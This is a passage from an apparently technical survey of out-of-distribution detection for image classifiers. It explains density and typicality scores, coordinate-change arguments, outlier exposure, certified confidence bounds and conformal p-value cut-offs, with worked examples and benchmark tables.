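which describes a shell around radius √d. With d = 1,000 and ε = 50, the shell runs from radius 30.0 to 33.2 and contains about 97% of the samples. The centre, which has the highest density of all, is excluded.

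To apply the same idea to a batch of M inputs, the test averages −log p(x) over the batch and measures how far this average is from H in either direction. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H as the average of −log p(x) over the training set, which worked better than averaging over images generated by the model. They then drew many batches of size M from held-out ID images and set the tolerance so that 99% of these batches fell within it.

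With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches of two, all house-number batches of ten, and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Batches help because averaging the scores of M inputs divides the spread by √M but leaves the gap between the two datasets unchanged. A gap of 1.5 standard deviations for single images becomes 4.7 for batches of ten. A detector that must decide whether to answer on a single photograph cannot use this averaging.

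For a single image, the plausibility score is −|−log p(x) − H|. If the training images average 3.4 bits per dimension, images at 2.4 and 4.4 receive the same score. Bomatter and colleagues found that this typicality score raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790. Against the faces in CelebA, the AUROC fell from 0.496 to 0.421, below chance. The faces' likelihoods clustered more tightly around the CIFAR-10 average than those of the CIFAR-10 images did, so the faces were scored as more typical. Natural photographs do not form a thin shell as the Gaussian's samples do. In the comparison with house numbers, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods, so the typicality score flagged them as out-of-distribution first.

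Larger batches cannot help the typicality test when in-distribution and OOD inputs have the same likelihoods. With Glow trained on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, and Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that no tolerance could reliably reject one and accept the other. A typicality score also depends on an assumption about where OOD inputs lie. If they were spread evenly through the space around the Gaussian, its centre would be the most plausible point, and ranking by density would give the best order.

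### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh showed that the order can reverse with a perfect model and even in one dimension. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, and these units depend on the coordinates that describe the input. If z = f(x) for an invertible function f, then in one dimension

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

If x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, then 0.8 ranks above 0.2. Recording the same inputs as z = x³ divides the density by the derivative, 3x². The new density is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), so 0.2 now ranks above 0.8. The last two columns of the table give the likelihood ratio when the OOD inputs are spread evenly over x.

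| x | z = x³ | ID density in x | ID density in z | Likelihood ratio in x | Likelihood ratio in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

No information has been lost, since anyone can recover x from z. Inputs with x between 0.19 and 0.21 have a total probability of 0.008 in both descriptions. But cubing shrinks that interval's width from 0.02 to about 0.0024, so the same probability gives a higher density.

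Le Lan and Dinh proved that a change of coordinates can impose almost any ranking. Their construction assumes that the ID density p is positive everywhere on a convex input space, and that the chosen score s(x) is continuous and never falls below some positive number. It replaces the last coordinate with the integral of p/s along that coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. The derivative of the new coordinate is p/s, so dividing the old density by it gives p/(p/s) = s. In the example, choosing s(x) = 2/(3x) gives z = x³. Choosing s(x) = 1 gives z = x², in which every input has density 1, so neither a density score nor a typicality test can tell any two inputs apart.

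A second theorem shows that fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, as a flow does when it maps images to a standard Gaussian, does not prevent this in two or more dimensions. For any two points, some continuous and invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The construction first flattens the distribution to a uniform one. It then rotates a small ball that contains both points, turning the inner layers by half a circle so that the points trade places, and the outer layers less and less until the edge stays still. Reversing the flattening restores the original distribution.

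Changing coordinates doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, because the ID and OOD densities are both divided by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels. Ranking by density alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs have a constant density in the chosen coordinates, so changing coordinates changes the assumed OOD distribution. For example, inputs spread evenly over z = x³ have density 3x² in x, which concentrates them near x = 1, so a ranking based on the density in z treats high values of x as suspicious.

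Le Lan and Dinh believe that, with unlimited data and model capacity, whether a method classifies an input as OOD should not depend on how the input is encoded. A defender of density scores can reply that designers choose coordinates for a reason. A good representation places similar objects close together, so it may be reasonable to assume that OOD inputs are spread uniformly there, even if that is a poor assumption for pixels. Le Lan and Dinh accept that representations carry useful prior knowledge and that nobody normally designs inputs to confuse a density model, but they object that researchers rarely justify their choice of representation. For example, camera sensors, image processing and resizing have already transformed the pixel values for purposes unrelated to detection.

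Digital images raise another difficulty for the theorem because they are discrete, so relabelling them does not change any image's probability. PixelCNN ranked house numbers above photographs by such probabilities, which shows that the reversal does not require a change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that probabilities still depend on arbitrary decisions about which inputs count as the same, such as the number of brightness levels or how a language model splits text into pieces. The main lesson still holds for discrete images. Ranking them by probability is optimal if every possible image is equally likely to be the OOD input, but nearly all possible images look like static.

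### Correcting the density

Several remedies replace the implicit uniform distribution with something closer to real OOD inputs. The background likelihood ratio, which Jie Ren and colleagues introduced for generative models in 2019, uses a second model trained on perturbed copies of the training images. The score is the original model's log-likelihood minus the second model's. Statistics that survive the perturbation raise both likelihoods and roughly cancel, while structure that the perturbation destroys raises the score. The designer has to decide how to perturb the images, and that decision determines what the detector ignores.

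Complexity correction uses a standard compression program in place of the second model. Suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per dimension under the generative model and 4 as a PNG file, while a photograph takes 3.5 and 6. Likelihood alone ranks the house number as more plausible. Subtracting the model's figure from the PNG figure gives a score of 1.6 for the house number and 2.5 for the photograph, so the photograph now ranks higher, as intended.

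Density of states estimation (DoSE) applies the idea of typicality to several statistics at once. For flows, these are the log-likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term. The detector estimates how each statistic is distributed over the training images, then adds up the log densities of a new image's three values. An unusually high or low value for any statistic lowers the image's plausibility score. Adding the log densities treats the statistics as independent, although the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two.

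Bomatter and colleagues compared these corrections, except the background ratio, on the same continuous flows. The table gives AUROCs, with their own method in the last column.

| ID images | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | DoSE | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
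| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Complexity correction fixes the well-known reversal but does worse than the uncorrected likelihood in four of the other five cases. When the training set is faces, it ranks most OOD images above the ID ones. If image complexity fully explained the reversals and PNG size measured complexity well, subtracting it should not make the rankings so much worse. The results also show why a correction needs testing on more than the dataset pair that inspired it.

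The scores against faces are low partly because Bomatter and colleagues tested carefully, shrinking the CelebA images to the size of CIFAR-10's. They cite another detector, DiffPath, whose AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which blurs them, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead.

### Testing the noise

Bomatter and colleagues' method uses the noise vector that the flow assigns to an image, rather than the image's density. If the flow is perfect and the image is ID, the vector's 3,072 entries behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One image therefore supplies a large sample, and ordinary statistical tests can check whether that sample fits the distribution.

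The Gaussian density of a vector depends only on its length, so it misses most departures from this pattern. For example, a vector of 1,000 entries that alternate between 1 and −1 has a squared length of exactly 1,000, so it is typical by the earlier definition. But random draws would practically never produce just two distinct values in regular alternation.

The method uses one test for each kind of departure. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the values of the entries, regardless of their position, with the normal distribution. The second statistic detects patterns by splitting the vector into frequencies and dividing the standard deviation of their power by the mean. Independent noise gives about 1. The alternating vector has all its power in one frequency and gives 31.6.

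For each of its two statistics, the detector computes the share of held-out in-distribution images with a lower value, then uses the larger share as the input's suspicion score. This puts the two tests on a common scale, but all inputs that exceed every held-out image on either statistic get the same top score, so the detector cannot rank them. In the comparison of CIFAR-10 with house numbers, 18 images tied for the top score.

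The noise test was best on five of the six pairs. On the 19 kinds of damage, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for the likelihood. It did especially well on JPEG compression, scoring 0.97 to DoSE's 0.65. DoSE was better on seven kinds, including reduced contrast, where the noise test scored only 0.60. Most of this damage leaves the object recognisable, so a classifier may not need to abstain on it.

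Theory supports the test less strongly than these results do. A perfect flow maps ID images to ordinary Gaussian noise, but it may map OOD images there too. Applying Le Lan and Dinh's swap to the noise would give an ID image's noise vector to an OOD image without changing the Gaussian, so the new flow would also be perfect. Detection therefore depends on how the trained network maps images absent from its training data, which the ID distribution does not determine.

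The network can also fail on familiar images. Bomatter and colleagues found that large plain backgrounds remained visible in the noise, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the Anderson–Darling test flagged them. The researchers attribute this to the network's design.

### Density in feature space

Järve and colleagues tested whether the reversal was specific to pixels. They kept the density score but trained a diffusion model on the feature vectors of an already trained ResNet-18 classifier.

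They also proved when a density score is the best possible one. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, the score must order inputs the same way as the likelihood ratio, which is possible only if all inputs with the same ID density also have the same OOD density. A uniform OOD distribution, which Bishop assumed, satisfies this condition, but so do some non-uniform ones, such as the earlier equal mixture of over- and underexposed photographs.

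Järve and colleagues conjecture that some transformation can always make the OOD inputs uniform. This is plausible for a single known OOD distribution, since Le Lan and Dinh use a similar flattening. But a designer would need to know that distribution to find the transformation, and with that knowledge could compute the likelihood ratio directly. The optimality result describes what a good feature space would have to achieve, but doesn't show that a classifier's features achieve it.

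In the experiments, the reversal did not occur. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the log density of the features distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. The next table gives averages over the near and far OOD datasets of the OpenOOD benchmark. "End-point density" is the Gaussian log density at the end of the diffusion path, without the term for spreading. The last column shows the best of six established post-hoc detectors, chosen separately for each row.

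| Training set and OOD type | Full density | End-point density | Single Gaussian | Gaussian mixture | Best established detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.629 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.648 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.636 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 | 0.751 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.649 | 0.837 |
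| ImageNet-200, far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.658 | 0.939 |

Järve and colleagues describe their densities as mostly comparable to the leading methods. That description is fair for CIFAR-10, but on the near OOD datasets for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the full density was barely better than chance. They suspect that the diffusion model was too small or not trained enough for 200 classes.

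They had more success there with a third score, which reached 0.809 on near OOD inputs and 0.857 on far ones. It takes the classifier's five most probable classes, measures the diffusion model's error in predicting added noise when conditioned on each class in turn, and applies softmax to the negated errors. The largest resulting value is the plausibility score. It measures how clearly one class fits better than the other four, so it is more like a confidence score than a density, and an input that fits all five classes badly could still score well.

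Järve and colleagues conclude from their comparison with simpler models that better density estimators detect better, except on ImageNet-200. The diffusion model beat the simpler ones on both CIFAR datasets. However, the Gaussian mixture did worse than the single Gaussian in five of the six rows, although it can represent more complicated shapes. This does not prove that a worse density estimator detected better, because a more flexible model does not always fit new data better. But it is consistent with the earlier brightness example, in which a Gaussian centred in the wrong place ranked overexposed photographs better than the correct one did. Training optimizes the values a density model assigns to familiar inputs, while the AUROC depends equally on the values it assigns to inputs that training never included.

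## Training a classifier to be less sure of unfamiliar inputs

Most of the detectors described so far are designed to interpret the classifier's output better without changing the classifier. A designer who can retrain the network can instead change how it responds to unfamiliar inputs, most directly by including some in the training data.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a large and varied set of outliers to the training data. They taught the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes whenever it saw one. With K classes, training minimises

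E_ID[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)].

The first term is the usual classification loss for an ID image x with label y. The second is lowest when the classifier assigns every class a probability of 1/K for the outlier x′. For the cat-and-dog classifier, that minimum is 0.69. If the classifier assigns an airplane a 0.68 probability of being a dog, the second term is 0.76, and at a probability of 0.95 it rises to 1.52. The weight λ sets how much the outliers affect the total loss, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

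In "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure", Hendrycks and colleagues trained existing image classifiers for ten more passes with outliers included. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, and the test outliers came from other datasets. With the maximum probability as the score, the average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of film reviews, exposure to sentences from Wikipedia raised the AUROC from 0.616 to 0.893.

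For this method to work, whatever separates the training images from these outliers must also separate them from later OOD inputs. Sometimes it works surprisingly well. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as the outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs.

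The loss function shows more exactly what the classifier learns. A network that minimised it perfectly would give class k the probability

p_k(x) = w · η_k(x) + (1 − w)/K, with w = r/(r + λ).

Here η_k(x) is the probability of class k if the input is ID, and r is the likelihood ratio of ID inputs to training outliers. The outliers stand in for the OOD distribution, and confidence rises with r. But confidence also depends on η, so an ambiguous ID image still gets a low score.

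### A class for everything else

In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) added a class for outliers, giving the network K + 1 outputs. Training uses the ordinary classification loss with every outlier labelled K + 1, so there is no λ to choose. The detector flags an input if the probability of the extra class is high enough.

A perfectly trained network would give the extra class a probability of 1/(1 + r), which depends only on the likelihood ratio. The table compares the two methods on three invented inputs, with λ = 0.5. We assume the airplane has the features the network uses to recognise dogs.

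| Input | Likelihood ratio r | η for cat and dog | Confidence after outlier exposure | Probability of the extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0, 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Cat and dog together | 10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Airplane | 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

Outlier exposure ranks the airplane above the photograph of a cat and a dog. Using an extra class instead gives the two in-distribution images equal scores and the airplane a much lower one, so in principle it avoids confusing an uncertain label with an unfamiliar input.

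Real networks may fall short of this. The extra class has a single weight vector, so it might capture only outliers whose features point in that vector's direction. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge this objection and answer it with experiments. Using 100,000 outliers from Tiny Images, they compared their AUROCs with published ones for outlier exposure, and the extra class did better in six of eight cases. For CIFAR-100 against photographs of scenes from Places365, its AUROC was 0.940, compared with 0.865 for outlier exposure. It did worse for CIFAR-100 against house numbers (0.854 compared with 0.869) and against random noise (0.900 compared with 0.957), the test images least like the photographs in Tiny Images.

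### When later outliers differ

Li and colleagues tested the extra class with a much narrower set of outliers. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It identified bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The formula predicts this result, because the likelihood ratio for a hamster depends on how often hamsters or similar things appear among the outliers, and this training set had none. Using only two kinds of outlier is a harsh test, and 100,000 varied photographs would cover more of the inputs that this network missed.

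Outlier exposure has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using a set of small photographs called TIN-597 as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the semantic-shift benchmarks, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs.

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark figures that support the same conclusion. For CIFAR-100, outlier exposure cut the FPR95 of the maximum probability from 54.8% to 30.7% on near OOD datasets, but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on far ones. For ImageNet-200, the AUROC on far OOD datasets fell slightly, from 0.901 to 0.890. Far OOD inputs are normally easier to detect, so the most likely explanation is that the training outliers resembled the near OOD images more than the far ones.

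Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy on familiar classes. They tested both networks under covariate shift, on images that included photographs from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by over 10%, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, chose λ so that the effect on accuracy was negligible. Both groups used a weight of 0.5, but Li and colleagues exposed the network to outliers throughout its training rather than only in a final stage, which may account for some of the difference.

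The perfect solution above would lose no accuracy, because adding the same amount to every class does not change which class comes first. But when w is small, a slight error in the network's output can change the label. If a blurred cat looks much more like the outliers than like the training images, w might be 0.02, and the network should then give "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49. This matters little if the system abstains on blurred photographs anyway, but a system that should still label them may get more of them wrong.

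### Disagreement between models

Ensembles and Bayesian approximations need no outliers. An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same ID data from different random starting points. A Bayesian approximation has a probability distribution over the network's parameters, from which the detector can draw as many versions of the network as it needs. In both cases, the detector averages the class probabilities over the versions. The entropy of that average, the predictive uncertainty, splits into two parts:

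H(average of p) = average of H(p) + I(Y; Θ).

The first part is aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions, which more data would not remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between the label Y and the parameters Θ. It is high when each version's prediction is confident but the predictions disagree.

| Input | Version A (cat, dog) | Version B (cat, dog) | Predictive | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
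|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog together | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The two inputs have identical average probabilities, so no confidence score computed from those averages can tell them apart, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty can. This is why many researchers regard the epistemic part as the principled signal for OOD detection. They expect it to grow as inputs move away from the training data.

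Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about which ID label is correct. With unlimited ID data, only one version of the network would remain and this uncertainty would vanish, even though the network could still be given an image of an airplane, for which no ID label is correct.

One experiment fitted a linear layer to features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. It used a Laplace approximation, which represents the distribution over parameters as a Gaussian. With more training data, the Gaussian narrowed and out-of-distribution detection worsened until it was close to that of a single network with fixed parameters.

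However, ID data do not always determine every parameter. Suppose the difference between the dog and cat logits is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the feature x₂ is 0 for every cat and dog but 3 for airplanes. Training on cats and dogs then gives no information about w₂, so networks that start with different random values of w₂ will keep them, and their outputs for airplanes will differ however much ID data they are trained on. The experiment was unlikely to show this because it fitted a linear layer to fixed features, and enough ID data will determine the weight of every feature that varies across that data.

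I think the reply narrows the objection without removing it.

Many training procedures shrink weights that the data do not support. Every network then ends with w₂ = 0, and their predictions for the airplane agree. If the predictions still differ, the size of the difference comes from the random starting values or the designer's prior, not from anything the networks learned about airplanes.

### The order of the other classes

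Denipitiyage and colleagues' RankOOD also trains without outliers. It uses a ranking of the classes for a single input, not a plausibility ranking of inputs. When a classifier recognises a dog, "cat" might usually come second and "truck" last. An airplane may get a high logit for "dog", but the other classes are less likely to follow in the usual order.

The method first finds a typical order for each class. It takes the training images that an ordinary classifier gets right and counts how often each class appears at each rank. An integer program then assigns a different class to each rank to maximize the total of the corresponding frequencies.

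Next, a new network learns to reproduce these orders. The Plackett–Luce model turns logits into a probability for a whole order π by choosing the classes one at a time, each time applying softmax to those that remain:

P(π) = Π_i [e^(l_(π_i)) / Σ_(j≥i) e^(l_(π_j))].

Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus α times −log P(π), where π is the typical order for the image's true class. Suppose the order for dogs is dog, cat, truck. An image with logits of 3 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck gives this order a probability of 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62. An image with logits of 3 for dog, 0 for cat and 2 for truck gives it a probability of 0.71 × 0.12 = 0.08. Both images have the same maximum probability and energy score, so only the order distinguishes them.

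The final score compares the logits with the typical order for the predicted class:

score = Σ_i w_i log softmax(u)_i, with u_i = l_(π_i)/γ^(m_i) − Ref_i.

Here m_i counts the ranks from i onwards at which the observed class differs from the typical one, and γ is at least 1. Ref_i is the 95th percentile of the logits at rank i among selected training images that the network classified correctly. The division is meant to penalise departures from the typical order, but it moves logits towards zero, so it raises negative ones.

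Training made the orders much more regular. Among CIFAR-10 images classified as airplanes, when all earlier ranks were correct, the last-ranked class was the expected one 92% of the time, compared with 55% for CIFAR-100 images. Averaged over three ID datasets, RankOOD had an FPR95 of 44.8% on near OOD inputs, compared with 52.6% for the maximum probability on an ordinary network and 34.3% for outlier exposure. It had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure only on ImageNet-200, at 50.1% compared with 52.3%. Denipitiyage and colleagues report this difference of 2.3 percentage points as a relative reduction of 4.3%.

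Most of the gain comes from the new training, not from checking the order. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, retraining lowered the FPR95 of the maximum probability from 24.2% to about 15%, and switching to the RankOOD score lowered it to 12.2%. Despite the label "without outliers", the score has an advantage because its weights w_i come from a regression on validation data that include OOD images. The integer program is also slow, taking about 24 minutes per class on the full ImageNet, although a simpler greedy search took a fifth of a second.

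### Proving a limit on confidence

None of these methods guarantees a low score for an unfamiliar input, and an attacker can exploit that. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) altered CIFAR-100 images to raise the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure. They changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible, and the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.110.

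A failed attack does not prove that a better one would also fail. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore computed an upper limit on the confidence that any alteration of this size could produce. Their method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper limits on the value of every unit, one layer at a time. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b from two pixels with values a = 0.50 and b = 0.30, which gives 0.70. If each pixel can change by up to 0.01, the output is at most 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and at least 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. The next layer takes these limits as its inputs, and so on up to the logits.

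The last step bounds the difference between every pair of logits. If d_kl is the most by which the logit of class k can exceed that of class l, confidence cannot be higher than the largest value over k of

1 / Σ_l e^(−d_kl).

With two classes, if "dog" can lead by at most 0.4 and "cat" by at most 0.1, confidence cannot exceed 0.60.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep this limit low on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, they proved that no permitted alteration could raise the probability of any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes above 22.7%. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The guaranteed AUROC uses each OOD image's upper limit in place of its actual confidence.

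| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Low confidence on attacked outliers | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| Low limit on the easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Low limit on all outliers | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

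The strongest guarantee reduces ordinary detection performance the most. Some of the outliers showed CIFAR-10 classes, so the network could keep its confidence limits low on all the outliers only by also becoming less confident on ID images. The method worked almost without a trade-off on house numbers, which differ more clearly from the outliers. There, the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.973, even with pixel changes of up to 0.03.

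Training on attacked outliers (third row) looks better than either certified network, but only against the attacks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) later broke two published defences with better attacks. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2024 survey, adds that training on attacked OOD images may make a network generalise less well on ID data, and that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the outliers.

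The certified networks were about as accurate as the same shallow network with ordinary training, but Meinke and colleagues point out that this accuracy was far below the best available. Depth is a problem because the limits loosen with each layer. For example, if two units both copy pixel a, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.02 to 0.02.

Their solution, ProoD, leaves the classifier uncertified. A second, smaller task goes to a separate network, which estimates the probability s(x) that an input is ID and which they train with interval bounds. The system combines the two:

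p_k(x) = s(x) · c_k(x) + (1 − s(x))/K,

where c_k is the classifier's probability for class k. This has the same form as the perfect solution for outlier exposure, with s in place of w. Since c_k cannot exceed 1, confidence is at most s_max(K − 1)/K + 1/K, where s_max is the upper limit on s. With ten classes and an s_max of 0.2, it cannot exceed 0.28, even if an attacker has made the classifier completely certain. The classifier can be any network, and Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary detection. They also constrain the last layer of the second network so that confidence falls far from the training data, which avoids the overconfidence of ReLU networks there.

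The second network's training gives ID and OOD inputs equal weight, so s tends to be low. Adding a constant Δ to its logit corrects for this, and amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are rarer. If one input in a hundred is OOD, Δ should be log 99, or about 4.6. But a higher Δ weakens the guarantee. In the example with ten classes, a Δ of only 2 raises s_max from 0.2 to 0.65 and the limit on confidence from 0.28 to 0.68. Meinke and colleagues set Δ by testing on the training outliers. They could not let the network learn it, because a higher Δ increases confidence on ID images, so training would keep raising it until no guarantee remained.

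## Choosing the cut-off

A plausibility score ranks inputs, but the designer still has to choose the cut-off below which the system flags them. The usual method sets this cut-off using only familiar inputs, so it can control the false alarm rate however poor the score is, but it cannot control the miss rate.

### A quantile of familiar scores

The designer holds some ID inputs out of training as a calibration set and computes their scores. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the designer sets the cut-off at the 5% quantile, the score that 5% of the calibration inputs fall below. New ID inputs come from the same distribution, so about 5% of them should fall below the cut-off too.

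The miss rate depends on the scores of OOD inputs, as the earlier brightness example showed, and the calibration set contains no such inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would still have a 5% false alarm rate under this rule, but it would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

The false alarm rate is also an average over all ID inputs. If hairless cats make up 4% of them, a detector could flag every hairless cat and 1% of the other ID inputs and still have a false alarm rate below 5%.

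### From ranks to p-values

Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, makes the quantile rule exact even for small calibration sets. With n calibration inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the cat-and-dog detector has 99 calibration images and flags any input with a p-value of 0.05 or less. If two of the calibration images score no higher than the airplane's 0.68, the airplane's p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, and the detector flags it. If 40 of them score no higher than the fox's 0.94, the fox's p-value is (1 + 40)/100 = 0.41, and the detector accepts it.

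The guarantee follows from counting positions. If there are no ties among the 99 calibration scores and the score of a new ID image, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when they are sorted. The image's p-value is its position from the bottom divided by 100, so it has a 5% chance of being in the bottom five and getting a p-value of 0.05 or less. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

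The p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores. Squaring all the scores changes no p-value, so using p-values avoids the earlier mistake of applying an old cut-off to a new scale. With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 99 images this is 1%, so the detector can meet a false alarm rate of 0.1% only by flagging nothing.

The argument assumes that the calibration inputs and the new ID input are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, adds that the training of the score must be independent of both the calibration data and the new input. A network is often more confident on images it trained on, so if the designer calibrated on those images, the cut-off would be too high and the false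 alarm rate would exceed 5%.

### The luck of one calibration set

The 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, but a company usually has one calibration set and uses it for months. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare this to a guarantee that holds on average across many researchers but not for each of them.

If the scores are continuous and the intended rate is α, the false alarm rate varies across calibration sets of n images according to a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, this distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the rate has a 9% chance of exceeding 8%. With 999 images, the standard deviation is 0.7 points and the chance of exceeding 8% is below 0.1%.

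Setting a cut-off for a low false alarm rate takes more calibration data, because few calibration scores lie near the cut-off. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration points, the actual rate is very unlikely to exceed 12% if the intended rate is 10%, but could well exceed 1.5% if the intended rate is 1%.

They also construct larger p-values with a stronger guarantee. For a chosen share of possible calibration sets, such as 90%, the false alarm rate stays within the intended limit at every possible cut-off. With 1,000 calibration points, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to about 0.0046. As a result, the detector flags fewer OOD inputs.

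### When most flags are wrong

The airplane's p-value of 0.03 does not mean it has a 3% chance of being ID, because that chance also depends on how common OOD inputs are and how they score.

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 80 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same 80 with a false alarm rate of 0.8%.

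However, a stricter cut-off normally catches fewer OOD inputs. In the brightness example, the cut-off with a 5% false alarm rate catches 64% of the overexposed photographs, and 11% of its flags are correct if 1% of all photographs are overexposed. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the share of correct flags to 58%, but the detector catches only 14% of the overexposed photographs.

When inputs arrive in batches, the designer can aim to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ID, at or below a limit α. The share counts as zero if the detector flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m. It then flags the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

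When OOD inputs are rare, the calibration set has to be large. Suppose a batch of 1,000 images contains ten OOD images and the target is 10%. To flag k images, the procedure needs the k-th lowest p-value to be at most 0.0001k. With 99 calibration images, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 images have that value. Even if all ten OOD images do, only about ten ID images will too. With 9,999 calibration images, p-values can go as low as 0.0001. If the ten OOD images all score below the whole calibration set, they are all flagged. On average, about one ID image has a p-value of 0.001 or less and may be flagged with them.

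All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, which makes them slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues show that this invalidates some standard methods, including Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to decide whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large, a Fisher test with an intended error rate of 5% raises a false alarm on 20.5% of purely ID batches.

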